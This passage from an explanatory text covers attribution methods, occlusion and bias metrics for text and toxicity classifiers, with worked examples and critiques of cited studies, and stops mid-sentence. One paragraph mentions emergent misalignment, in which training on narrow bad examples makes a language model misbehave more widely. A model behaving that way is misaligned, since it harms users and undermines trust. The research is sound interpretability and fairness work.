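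On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model also had better sufficiency, meaning that the top patches alone came closer to preserving the original confidence. But MCal trains the model to keep its original answer when patches are missing, so this improvement is close to what the training aimed for. Removing the top patches had less effect after the correction, which Sridhar and colleagues count as robustness. On DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness measure, the same change would make the explanations score worse.

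They did not test MCal on ImageNet, where the crossword problem arose. With 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ have about a million entries, and they warn that such a large correction could overfit. A linear correction also can't recover information that the network has lost by the time it computes its logits, so no choice of $W$ will help if black squares have removed all trace of the flatworm by then.

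### Whether it is still the same model

Someone auditing a classifier wants to know what that classifier relies on, and some of these remedies change it:

| Remedy | What it changes | Same answers for complete images? |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | The input | Yes |
| Dropping tokens | Which patches the transformer processes | Yes |
| Layer masking | How each layer handles the gap | Yes |
| MCal | The outputs | Not necessarily |
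| Retraining | The network's weights | Not necessarily |

Retraining changes the most, and it produces a different network, which is a particular problem when looking for unintended bias. When a network is trained with half of each image missing, any given cue is often missing too, so the network may learn to rely less on the shortcut that an auditor is looking for. The auditor could then find no bias in the retrained network even if the original is biased.

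MCal keeps the original network but adds a layer that learns from data. Because this layer learns to predict the original answer from whatever remains, it could amplify faint signals in the logits from backgrounds that usually accompany an object. Those backgrounds might then get credit that the original network never gave them. With a separate correction for each level of removal, removing one more patch can also switch the correction, and part of the change in output would then come from that switch.

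None of this matters much if the corrected model is the one in use, as Sridhar and colleagues intend, because the explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions, though not the uncorrected one.

Dropping tokens or layer masking seems better for auditing an existing model when its internals are accessible, because both keep the original weights and leave the model's answer for the complete image unchanged. An auditor who can see only the outputs can try two very different fills, such as grey and inpainting, and can also remove random regions of the same size and shape. If covering a cow's head with grey lowers the score for "cow" no more than covering a random region with the same outline, the drop is not good evidence that the head mattered.

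## Explanations that favour certain words or positions

Missingness bias is a shift in a model's predictions. An explanation method can also skew the scores themselves by repeatedly favouring certain parts of a text when the task gives no reason to. This explanation bias is lexical when the method favours certain words or punctuation marks, and positional when it favours certain places, such as the start of a text.

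A single explanation can't reveal such a preference. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a software library for comparing explanation methods, gives the example "Great movie for a great nap!". A sentiment classifier rated it positive with a probability of 0.92. Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that hides tokens in groups, gave the second "great" a score of 0.35, while LIME gave it -0.24. The disagreement could be specific to this sentence. A bias is a pattern over many texts, and to recognise one we need to know what the scores would look like without it.

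### Texts with nothing to learn

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) made artificial texts in which no word or position deserves more credit than another. Each text has 20 tokens in random order and a random label. One dataset uses only "table", "the" and full stops, another uses only full stops and commas, and the last uses a shuffled set of different punctuation marks. Each dataset has 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing.

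They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a redesigned version from 2024, on each dataset with ten random seeds. As intended, the classifiers did no better than chance on new texts. The researchers then explained the predictions with six methods and recorded only the top-scoring token in each text. LIME and Partition SHAP work by removing tokens. The other four use gradients:

- Vanilla Gradient measures how fast the output changes as a token's embedding changes.
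- Integrated Gradient averages such gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient × Input multiply these results by the embedding itself.

For each method $a$, let $P_a$ be the share of top tokens found at each position, or the share belonging to each word. Kamp and colleagues compare such distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, defines as

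$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}{2}}, \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The three measures are

$$\text{Bias-cons}_a = \text{average of } \text{JS}\big(P_a^{(s)}, P_a^{(t)}\big) \text{ over all pairs of seeds } s, t$$

$$\text{Bias-agg}_a = \text{JS}(P_a, U)$$

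$$\text{Bias-attr}_a = \text{average of } \text{JS}(P_a, P_b) \text{ over all other methods } b$$

Bias-cons is the distance between seeds, so a low value means that a method's preferences stay similar when the model is retrained. Bias-agg is the distance between the ten pooled runs and the uniform distribution $U$, in which every position or word is equally likely to rank first. Bias-attr is the distance from the other methods.

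Suppose a method explains 100 four-word texts and picks the first word 70 times and each of the others 10 times. An unbiased method would pick each position 25 times, so $M$ is 0.475 for the first position and 0.175 for the rest. The two divergences are

$$0.7 \log_2\frac{0.7}{0.475} + 0.3 \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.175} \approx 0.149$$

$$0.25 \log_2\frac{0.25}{0.475} + 0.75 \log_2\frac{0.25}{0.175} \approx 0.154$$

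Their average is 0.152, and its square root, 0.39, is the Bias-agg. Natural logarithms would give 0.32, so figures from different programs may not be comparable.

In the artificial texts, Vanilla Gradient was the most biased method, and with ModernBERT it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated Gradient favoured positions more evenly but preferred full stops to commas. LIME and Integrated Gradient were roughly the most consistent across seeds. Vanilla Gradient for BERT and Integrated Gradient × Input for ModernBERT were the least consistent.

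ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias overall than BERT but more lexical bias, with an average Bias-agg over the six methods of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 on the three datasets, against 0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 for BERT.

Recording only the top token probably makes these preferences look stronger than they are. A classifier with nothing to learn may respond weakly and about equally to all 20 tokens, but one must still be ranked highest. A tiny advantage for the first position could then put its token on top in most cases.

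### Why the faithfulness tests missed it

Kamp and colleagues expected a biased method to look unfaithful too, so they calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. (Their prose swaps the two, but their formulas match DeYoung and colleagues' definitions.) On the shuffled punctuation marks, Vanilla Gradient scored 0.00 on both measures with both models, and the other methods all scored within 0.07 of zero. The researchers conclude that these measures can't detect a biased method when the model has failed to learn the task, but that scores near zero correctly show that the model exploited no pattern in the data.

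The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the measures use the probability of the correct label, and here the labels are random. Suppose removing the first token lowers the probability of class A by 0.2 and raises the probability of class B by 0.2. If a method picks this token whichever class it is explaining, the measured drop is 0.2 for half the texts and -0.2 for the other half. The average is zero even though removing the token changes the model's probabilities every time. Using the probability of the predicted class instead would avoid this cancellation.

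### The method's preference or the model's

The experiment removes any good reason for a model to prefer certain words or positions, but the model can still learn a preference from chance patterns in its training data. Among 8,000 randomly labelled texts, those starting with a comma may happen to have one label slightly more often. A network that learns this pattern does use the first token, and a faithful explanation should mark it. Chance-level accuracy on new texts shows that the pattern does not help predict their labels, but the network may still be using it.

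The differences between seeds suggest that the trained model does matter. Kamp and colleagues simulated sets of ten models whose top tokens fell at random positions, and found that the distances between real runs were larger than those between simulated runs for every combination of model, method and dataset (p < 0.05). They use this to show that the patterns are more than noise. The method and the data were the same in all ten runs, so a preference that changes with the seed must depend partly on the network. Either the network itself had an unusual preference, or the method reacted to some irrelevant property of its weights.

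Pooling the runs cancels tendencies that differ in direction between runs, but not those that all ten networks inherited from the same pre-trained model. Tendencies to favour certain positions are well known in larger models. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes how these models overemphasise the beginning or end of a document and neglect the middle.

Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg mixes the model's bias with the method's. In their conclusion, however, they expect the bias to come from the method and not the model, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. Their opening claim, that bias can be a product of the method, the model type and the seed, fits the results better.

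Artificial texts make it easier to tell whether a position preference comes from the model or the explanation method. Changing one full stop to a comma produces another text of the same kind, so the altered input is not out-of-distribution. Researchers could make this change at every position and measure the average change in the output. If the output changes most at the first position, the model has a position preference. If it changes equally at every position but the method still picks the first token, the preference comes from the method.

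### Three causal sentences in every order

For a more natural test, Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to detect causal language, such as "because" or "depends on". Each input joined three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, from documents on climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion. The dataset included all six orders of every trio, which gave 5,400 training texts and 600 test texts. The classifiers were almost perfect, with F1 scores above 0.98.

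Across the six orders, each sentence appears twice in each position. If one sentence has the strongest causal signal, a method that always finds it will therefore pick each position equally often, which justifies a uniform baseline for sentence positions.

The two removal methods, Partition SHAP and LIME, gave very different results. On causal texts with ModernBERT, Partition SHAP had a Bias-agg of 0.11, the highest of the six methods, while LIME's was 0.01. A method that picks one sentence position 46 percent of the time and the other two 27 percent each would score 0.11, so even the larger bias is moderate. The ten runs made 3,000 picks, and random variation alone could produce a score of about 0.01 in that many independent picks. LIME also remained consistent across seeds. For BERT, Integrated Gradient and its version multiplied by the input varied most, with Bias-cons values of 0.13 and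 0.15.

Explanations for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. This could again reflect the model's own behaviour. Any one of the three causal sentences would be enough for the right answer, so BERT could rely more on the last one without making mistakes. A simple check would be to combine one causal sentence with two non-causal ones and see whether BERT responds more strongly when the causal sentence comes last.

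This redundancy also makes the gap between LIME and Partition SHAP harder to interpret, because the two methods could rank interchangeable signals differently without either being wrong. But the model's preference alone can't explain both sets of scores, since they differ.

### No uniform baseline for ordinary text

In ordinary text, some words and positions matter more than others. Film reviews may put their verdict at the end, and "terrible" should usually get a higher score than "the". A method that spread its top scores evenly over all words and positions would therefore be suspect.

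One alternative is to compare methods on the same model. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied the same six methods to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI. They recorded the four tokens that each method ranked highest in each pair. For Integrated Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient × Input, about 10 percent of each method's top tokens were punctuation. LIME, Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient selected kinds of words that were closer to those people had marked.

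Two explanation methods can favour different words in the same two-word phrase, such as "the ships". In 1,951 such phrases where Vanilla Gradient picked the noun, Gradient × Input picked "the" or "a" 899 times. Both methods explained the same network, so the network's preferences alone can't account for the difference. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens suggest that a method that marks a full stop may be detecting something important nearby without locating the exact token. If so, an apparent preference for punctuation is partly an error in locating the important token.

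Another option is to compare each kind of word's share of the scores with its share of the text. *TAME* (2026) does this for training data instead of inputs, scoring tokens by how much they contribute to emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. In the responses used to train a Llama model, medical terms made up 2.9 percent of the tokens but 0.44 percent of the score in the top percentile. Words expressing unwarranted certainty made up 5.3 percent of the tokens and 12.9 percent of that score.

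Those figures could reflect rarity, because less predictable tokens tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). *TAME* therefore compares tokens of similar predictability. Words expressing certainty were still overrepresented in all five groups, so rarity alone doesn't explain the figures. The uneven share still isn't necessarily a bias, because the words' high scores may be accurate. Checking this requires changing or removing the words and observing the effect on the model.

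### Outliers among methods

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens cautiously defend distrusting a method when several others agree with each other but not with it, on the principle that a finding is more likely to be right if different methods confirm it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok later found that the method furthest from the others was often also the furthest from uniform. On causal texts, this was Integrated Gradient for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT.

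That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures are mathematically linked. The Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. If Partition SHAP is 0.11 from uniform and LIME is 0.01 from it, the two methods must be between 0.10 and 0.12 apart. When most methods are close to uniform, the one furthest from uniform will almost inevitably be the furthest from the rest.

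The methods are also not independent of one another. LIME and Partition SHAP both remove tokens, and three of the four gradient methods either integrate gradients or multiply them by the input. A vote among methods therefore favours whichever family has more members, just as removal tests favour explanations that remove words the same way. If five methods shared a mistake, the one correct method would have the highest Bias-attr. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens themselves note that some methods may agree by design. An outlying score is a good reason to examine a method more closely, preferably on an input whose correct explanation is known.

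### How readers judge the colours

Even unbiased scores can mislead people who misread them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff and colleagues tested whether superficial features such as word length affect how people interpret coloured words in restaurant reviews. A longer word fills a larger coloured area, so it may look more important than a shorter word with the same colour strength.

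In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how people judge the next. They showed crowd workers 150 Wikipedia sentences with words coloured by importance and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. Participants rated how important they thought one random word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis included 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw real SHAP values.

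Random scores are useful here because a word's score has no connection to its neighbour's. In that experiment, a word's own colour had by far the strongest effect on its importance rating. If the word to the left belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York", a stronger colour on "New" raised the rating of "York", at least when "York" had a medium score. With unrelated neighbours on either side, a word looked less important next to a more strongly coloured one.

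Of the four kinds of neighbouring word tested (left or right, same phrase or not), only a right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had no significant effect with random scores (p = 0.578). With SHAP values, only that kind had a significant effect (p = 0.01). Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because neighbouring SHAP values depend on each other, though the group shown SHAP values was also smaller. The experiments give reasonable evidence that neighbouring words can affect how people read a score, but no reliable rule for predicting the direction of the effect. Word length also affected the ratings in both experiments.

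Jacovi and colleagues limit their claim to settings like theirs, with English text, crowd workers and coloured words. Reading a word's score as a number still seems safer than judging it by its colour when checking whether a filter reacts to "Muslim" in a longer phrase.

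## Definitions of unintended bias in a text classifier

A high occlusion score on "Muslim" shows at most that the word affected a filter's output. Whether that effect is a bias depends on what the filter is supposed to do. Researchers have also defined unintended bias in different ways, so the same model can be biased under one definition and not under another.

The term "unintended bias" spread because a classifier labeled harmless sentences as toxic. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people away. Early versions gave very high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended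 Bias Mitigation from Lists*, give "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as another sentence such classifiers misclassify.

The network had learned this from its data. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If 9.6 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Because the word did predict toxicity in this collection, measuring accuracy on more comments from the same source would reveal little of the problem.

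### Unequal performance

Dixon and colleagues started from the common definition that a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They rarely knew who had written a comment, so they narrowed the definition to comments about groups, and then to comments containing particular identity terms. Under their final definition, a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. This bias is easy to measure, but the definition misses comments that discuss a group without naming it, for example by mentioning same-sex marriage.

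They call the bias "unintended" because a toxicity filter is supposed to discriminate against toxic comments. They also distinguish bias from unfairness, which is the harm a model does when people use it. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" too highly:

- If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the model is unfair to people who want to use the word.
- If moderators review every comment before publication, highest scores first, comments with "gay" appear sooner and everyone else waits longer.
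- If the website publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may do no harm to commenters.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put 50 identity terms into sentence templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless ("I am ..."). They then compared the false positive rate for each term $t$, the share of harmless sentences wrongly labelled toxic, with the overall rate:

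$$\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_t \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|$$

A similar sum covers false negatives. Adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages that contained the worst-affected terms cut the false positive sum from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding random passages raised it slightly. A sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50, so these figures probably combine the ten networks trained for each condition. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 0.15 to 0.11.

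### Measures that need no threshold

Error rates depend on the score above which a website treats a comment as toxic. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on this threshold. It is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Calculating AUC separately for each group can hide a bias. Dixon and colleagues invented a model that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. Its AUC was 0.93 for each group of comments separately (those with "tall", "average" and "short"), but 0.79 for all of them together. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares comments that mention a group with the "background", which is all the other comments.

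Here is an invented example with eight comments:

| Comment | Toxic? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks for fixing the link | No | 0.05 |
| The match starts at eight | No | 0.10 |
| You are a waste of space | Yes | 0.60 |
| Shut up, you idiot | Yes | 0.92 |
| My Muslim neighbour is a dentist | No | 0.65 |
| Many Muslims fast during Ramadan | No | 0.75 |
| Muslims are revolting | Yes | 0.90 |
| I can't stand Muslims | Yes | 0.95 |

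Let $T$ and $H$ be random toxic and harmless comments, with $g$ for those that mention Muslims and $b$ for the background. The five measures are:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | $P(f(T_g) > f(H_g))$ | 1 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | $P(f(T_b) > f(H_g))$ | 0.5 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | $P(f(T_g) > f(H_b))$ | 1 |
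| Negative average equality gap | $\tfrac12 - P(f(H_b) > f(H_g))$ | 0.5 |
| Positive average equality gap | $\tfrac12 - P(f(T_b) > f(T_g))$ | 0.25 |

"Positive" here means toxic. Subgroup AUC is 1.0 because both toxic comments about Muslims score higher than both harmless ones. BPSN AUC is only 0.5 because "You are a waste of space" scores lower than both harmless comments about Muslims. Any threshold low enough to remove that insult would also remove the harmless comments about the dentist and Ramadan.

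The equality gaps run from -0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means that comments about the group tend to score higher than background comments with the same label. (The paper also gives the positive equality gap as an integral, which is printed with the opposite sign, but its results follow the version here.) The gaps can reveal score shifts too small to make any harmless comment score higher than a toxic one.

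An early version of Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service used by many platforms, had much the same problem as the invented filter. On template sentences with "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. A later version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91, but the negative gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, which means harmless sentences with "homosexual" still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 95 percent of the time.

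With real comments, these measures cannot show that the identity word caused the difference, because harmless comments about one group may come from angrier discussions and contain more swearing. Templates avoid this problem by putting every term in the same sentences, but those sentences are much simpler than real comments.

### Swapping names and groups

Another definition of bias considers how a model's output changes when its input changes. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swap names. Their model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69, although the two sentences express the same hostility.

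They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "her" with the names of controversial public figures. If $x_n$ is comment $x$ with name $n$, their main measures are

$$\text{ScoreSens}(n) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[f(x_n) - f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{ScoreDev} = \text{average over } x \text{ of the standard deviation of } f(x_n) \text{ across names}$$

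$$\text{ScoreRange} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\max_n f(x_n) - \min_n f(x_n)\big]$$

ScoreSens shows whether a particular name raises or lowers scores, and the other two show how much the choice of name matters. None of them requires labeled comments.

ScoreRange was between 0.10 and 0.12 for the toxicity model and between 0.36 and 0.42 for a sentiment model. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names. But its scores run from -1 to 1, while toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, so its ScoreRange is less than twice as large on the same scale.

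A fourth measure, LabelDist, compares the set of comments labelled toxic before a swap with the set labelled toxic afterwards. Of the comments labelled toxic before or after the swap, between 10 and 40 percent were in only one of the two sets, depending on the threshold. Small changes in score can therefore decide whether a website deletes a comment.

Individual unfairness applies the same idea to groups. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compare a comment with versions that name other groups:

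$$\text{IU}(x) = \left|f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g'} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right|$$

Here $x^{(g')}$ is the comment with group $g'$ in place of the original group, and $m$ is the number of other groups. Because the average comes before the absolute value, increases and decreases in the score can cancel out. If a comment about Muslims scores 0.6, the Christian version 0.4 and the Jewish version 0.8, the comment's individual unfairness is zero.

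*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by averaging the absolute differences, which gives 0.2 in the same example. The paper's baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

### Swapping is not deleting

Swapping an identity term tests whether it matters which group a comment mentions. Deleting the term tests whether the mention itself matters. Two invented classifiers show how far apart the results can be:

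| Sentence | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| My Muslim neighbour called | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| My Christian neighbour called | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| My neighbour called | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| *Change from swapping "Muslim" for "Christian"* | 0 | 0.25 |
| *Change from deleting "Muslim"* | 0.50 | 0 |

Suppose any mention of religion raises classifier A's toxicity score by the same amount, while classifier B's score is unaffected by "Muslim" but lowered by "Christian". Occluding "Muslim" in a comment would reveal a problem only in A, and swapping it for "Christian" would reveal one only in B.

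Garg and colleagues built a real classifier much like A by replacing every identity term on their list with the same marker. Swapping one listed term for another could not change its output, so it passed their test perfectly. But it gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove both.

A classifier that was equally biased against every identity term would also pass Dixon and colleagues' test, because all their templates contain an identity term. BPSN AUC can detect this bias if the background includes comments that mention no group.

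### Necessary and sufficient identity terms

An identity term can matter to a correct prediction. "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not, so a good hate speech classifier has to take account of the word "women". It should not treat every comment containing "women" as hateful, though. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give the word two scores to separate these cases:

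$$\text{necessity} = P\big(f(c_{i \to a'}) = \text{not hateful} \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = \text{hateful}\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\big(f(c_{i \to a}) = \text{hateful} \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = \text{not hateful}\big)$$

Here $c$ is a random text similar to the original, $a$ is the term at position $i$, and $a'$ is something else in its place. Necessity is the chance that replacing "women" makes a hateful prediction disappear. Sufficiency is the chance that inserting "women" into a text classified as harmless makes the prediction hateful. In a good classifier, "women" in "I hate women" should have fairly high necessity and low sufficiency. (DeYoung and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a drop in probability, so low values are good there for a different reason.)

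In practice, Balkır and colleagues estimate both scores more simply:

1. Hide random sets of words, and fill the gaps with a language model trained only on harmless comments. One replacement for "I hate women" was "I hate surprises".
2. For necessity, use the sets that include the identity term, and count how often the prediction changes.
3. For sufficiency, keep the identity term and replace other words, and count how often the prediction stays hateful.

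The model that fills in text is trained on harmless comments because a model trained on all comments might fill in the rest of a comment containing "Muslims" with abuse. The classifier would then correctly label the result hateful.

They tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to expose particular weaknesses. They calculated the scores for "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences, then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups:

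| Training data and label | Women: necessity | Women: sufficiency | Women: false alarms | Muslims: necessity | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
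| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

One of Balkır and colleagues' three hypotheses was that identity terms would be less necessary for classifiers trained on abuse, since abuse need not target a group. This held in five of the six comparisons.

As expected, high sufficiency also went with false alarms. Over the twelve pairs of classifier and group, the correlation is about 0.95, compared with 0.76 for SHAP scores and 0.62 for LIME scores. This is not very surprising, because estimating sufficiency means putting the term into mostly harmless text and checking for a hateful prediction, which is nearly the same as testing for false alarms. Still, a single SHAP score can miss a bias that sufficiency detects.

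The last hypothesis was that classifiers with low necessity would wrongly flag abuse that does not target a protected group, such as "You make me sick". The classifier with the lowest necessity flagged 72 percent of abuse against individuals, and the one with the highest flagged none. But the low-necessity classifier was trained to detect abuse, so flagging those sentences was correct. It also flagged 37 percent of sentences attacking objects, such as cauliflower, which is better evidence of a fault.

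### Slurs, reclaimed slurs and hateful comparisons

A slur used as an insult is legitimate evidence of toxicity, so Wang and colleagues exclude slurs from their tests. If a test replaced a slur with the neutral name of another group, a large drop in score would count as individual unfairness even though the classifier was right. Group measures handle this better because the comment is already labeled toxic. But if nearly every comment with the slur is toxic, subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC depend on the few harmless examples, such as victims quoting what someone called them.

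Reclaimed slurs are harder because members of the targeted group use them to express pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators to judge posts containing slurs against their own communities. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. The annotators received no training and often lacked context, which may have lowered agreement, but their interviews suggest that they also disagreed because of their own experiences. Borkan and colleagues' measures assume reliable labels, so for reclaimed slurs the result could depend on whose judgement counts as correct.

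The author's identity can also matter, because the same words can be a greeting from one person and an insult from another. A classifier that receives only the text must give both posts the same score, and swapping or deleting words cannot reveal the missing information about the author.

*SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, cites results for the toxicity classifier Detoxify on sentences with reclaimed queer slurs. Detoxify's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.25 for speech by group members and 0.59 for speech by outsiders. Some of the gap could arise because harmful comments are rarer among group members, which lowers F1 even when error rates are the same.

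As Perspective is withdrawn, platforms are turning to language models that follow a written policy, but newer systems have not solved this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on reclaimed slurs, and none reliably agreed with community judgement. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

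Sometimes the group named is what makes a comment hateful. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should score them differently. Names can matter in the same way, as Prabhakaran and colleagues show by comparing "he is like Hitler" with "he is like Gandhi". Necessity allows for these cases because a high value is not automatically a fault.

Garg and colleagues tried to avoid such pairs by measuring swaps mainly in harmless comments. They also trained a classifier to give almost the same score after any swap. They found 83 toxic comments that this classifier missed but the original had caught. One author judged that in 27 of these, a swap should have changed the answer. Training a model to pass the swap test can therefore make it worse at detecting toxic comments about the groups that people insult most.

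### When the measures disagree

A model can look fair when someone swaps the groups and unfair when someone compares error rates. Wang and colleagues trained one BERT classifier normally and another with extra copies of the training comments in which the groups were swapped. Garg and colleagues compared their baseline with the "blind" classifier that replaced identity terms with a marker. All figures are in percentage points, and lower is better:

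| Classifier | Average change from swapping | Gap in false alarms | Gap in missed toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal training | 3.17 | 0.50 | 10.04 |
| BERT, with swapped copies | 0.50 | 5.88 | 18.45 |
| Garg and colleagues' baseline | 14.0 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Garg and colleagues' blind version | 0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |

The BERT figures compare comments about Black and white people. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of BERT, and the one with swapped copies had the lowest individual unfairness on race but the largest gap in false alarms.

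The measures can disagree because a swap changes only the group named in a comment, while error rates compare different comments. Suppose a filter ignores identity words but wrongly flags friendly swearing. If people swear more in harmless comments about group A, the filter might flag 10 percent of those comments and 4 percent of harmless comments about group B. Swapping the group names would not change its decisions. If the filter then became more likely to flag comments that name group B, its false alarm rate for that group could also rise to 10 percent, and this second bias would make the error rates equal.

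In the BERT experiment, training on swapped copies may similarly have removed one bias that had been hiding another, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. Swapping is the better test of whether an identity word itself changes the score, but finding out whose harmless comments a website deletes requires counting the errors on real comments.

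## Using removal to detect and reduce bias in text classifiers

If removing "Muslim" from a comment sharply lowers its score from a toxicity filter, the filter relied heavily on that word. Occlusion uses this reasoning to look for bias, and it works on systems whose internals are secret. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services from their outputs alone, using about five million queries, and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech.

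### From reliance to bias

A classifier can be right to rely on an identity term, such as "women" in "I hate women." To call the reliance a bias, an auditor also has to show that the classifier uses the term when it shouldn't, or treats one group's name differently from another's without good reason.

Removing words other than the identity term can also reveal bias. Balkır and colleagues tested a hate speech classifier on "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims. Replacing the identity term almost always made the hateful prediction disappear, with a necessity of 0.99 for "women" and 1.00 for "Muslims", so testing only those terms would have shown almost no difference. But the necessity of "disgust" was 0.96 in the sentence about women and only 0.20 in the one about Muslims. The classifier needed hardly any sign of hostility to label a sentence about Muslims hateful,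 which fits its many false alarms on harmless sentences about them.

Averaged SHAP scores can hide the same problem. "Muslims" had similar average scores in two of the classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although one wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless sentences about Muslims as the other.

Another way to measure bias is to compare different groups' names in the same sentence. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes a method that replaces the group's name with a neutral placeholder, then measures how far each real name moves the probability of hate from that baseline. The variance of these changes across names is its measure of bias. Like swapping, this misses a filter that reacts equally to every group, so the size of the individual changes matters too.

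### A penalty on identity terms

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues used removal scores to change a classifier as well as inspect it. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Hate speech made up 2,027 of the Gab posts and 1,059 of the Stormfront sentences.

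To find words that might bias a classifier, the researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 identity terms from the words with the largest weights. The list includes "muslim", "gay" and "women", but also general words such as "religion" and "race". For Stormfront, they used ten of the 25. They then calculated SOC scores, which average a word's effect over many likely contexts, for the BERT classifier trained on Gab. "Jews", "islam" and "muslim" were among the 20 words with the highest average scores.

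They tested for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the 25 terms in equal numbers. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted any article labelled hateful as a false alarm. The Gab classifier labelled 22 percent of the articles hateful.

The simplest remedy is to delete the terms from every text, in training and in use. This cut false alarms to 10 percent, but the classifier also caught fewer hateful posts. Kennedy and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training objective:

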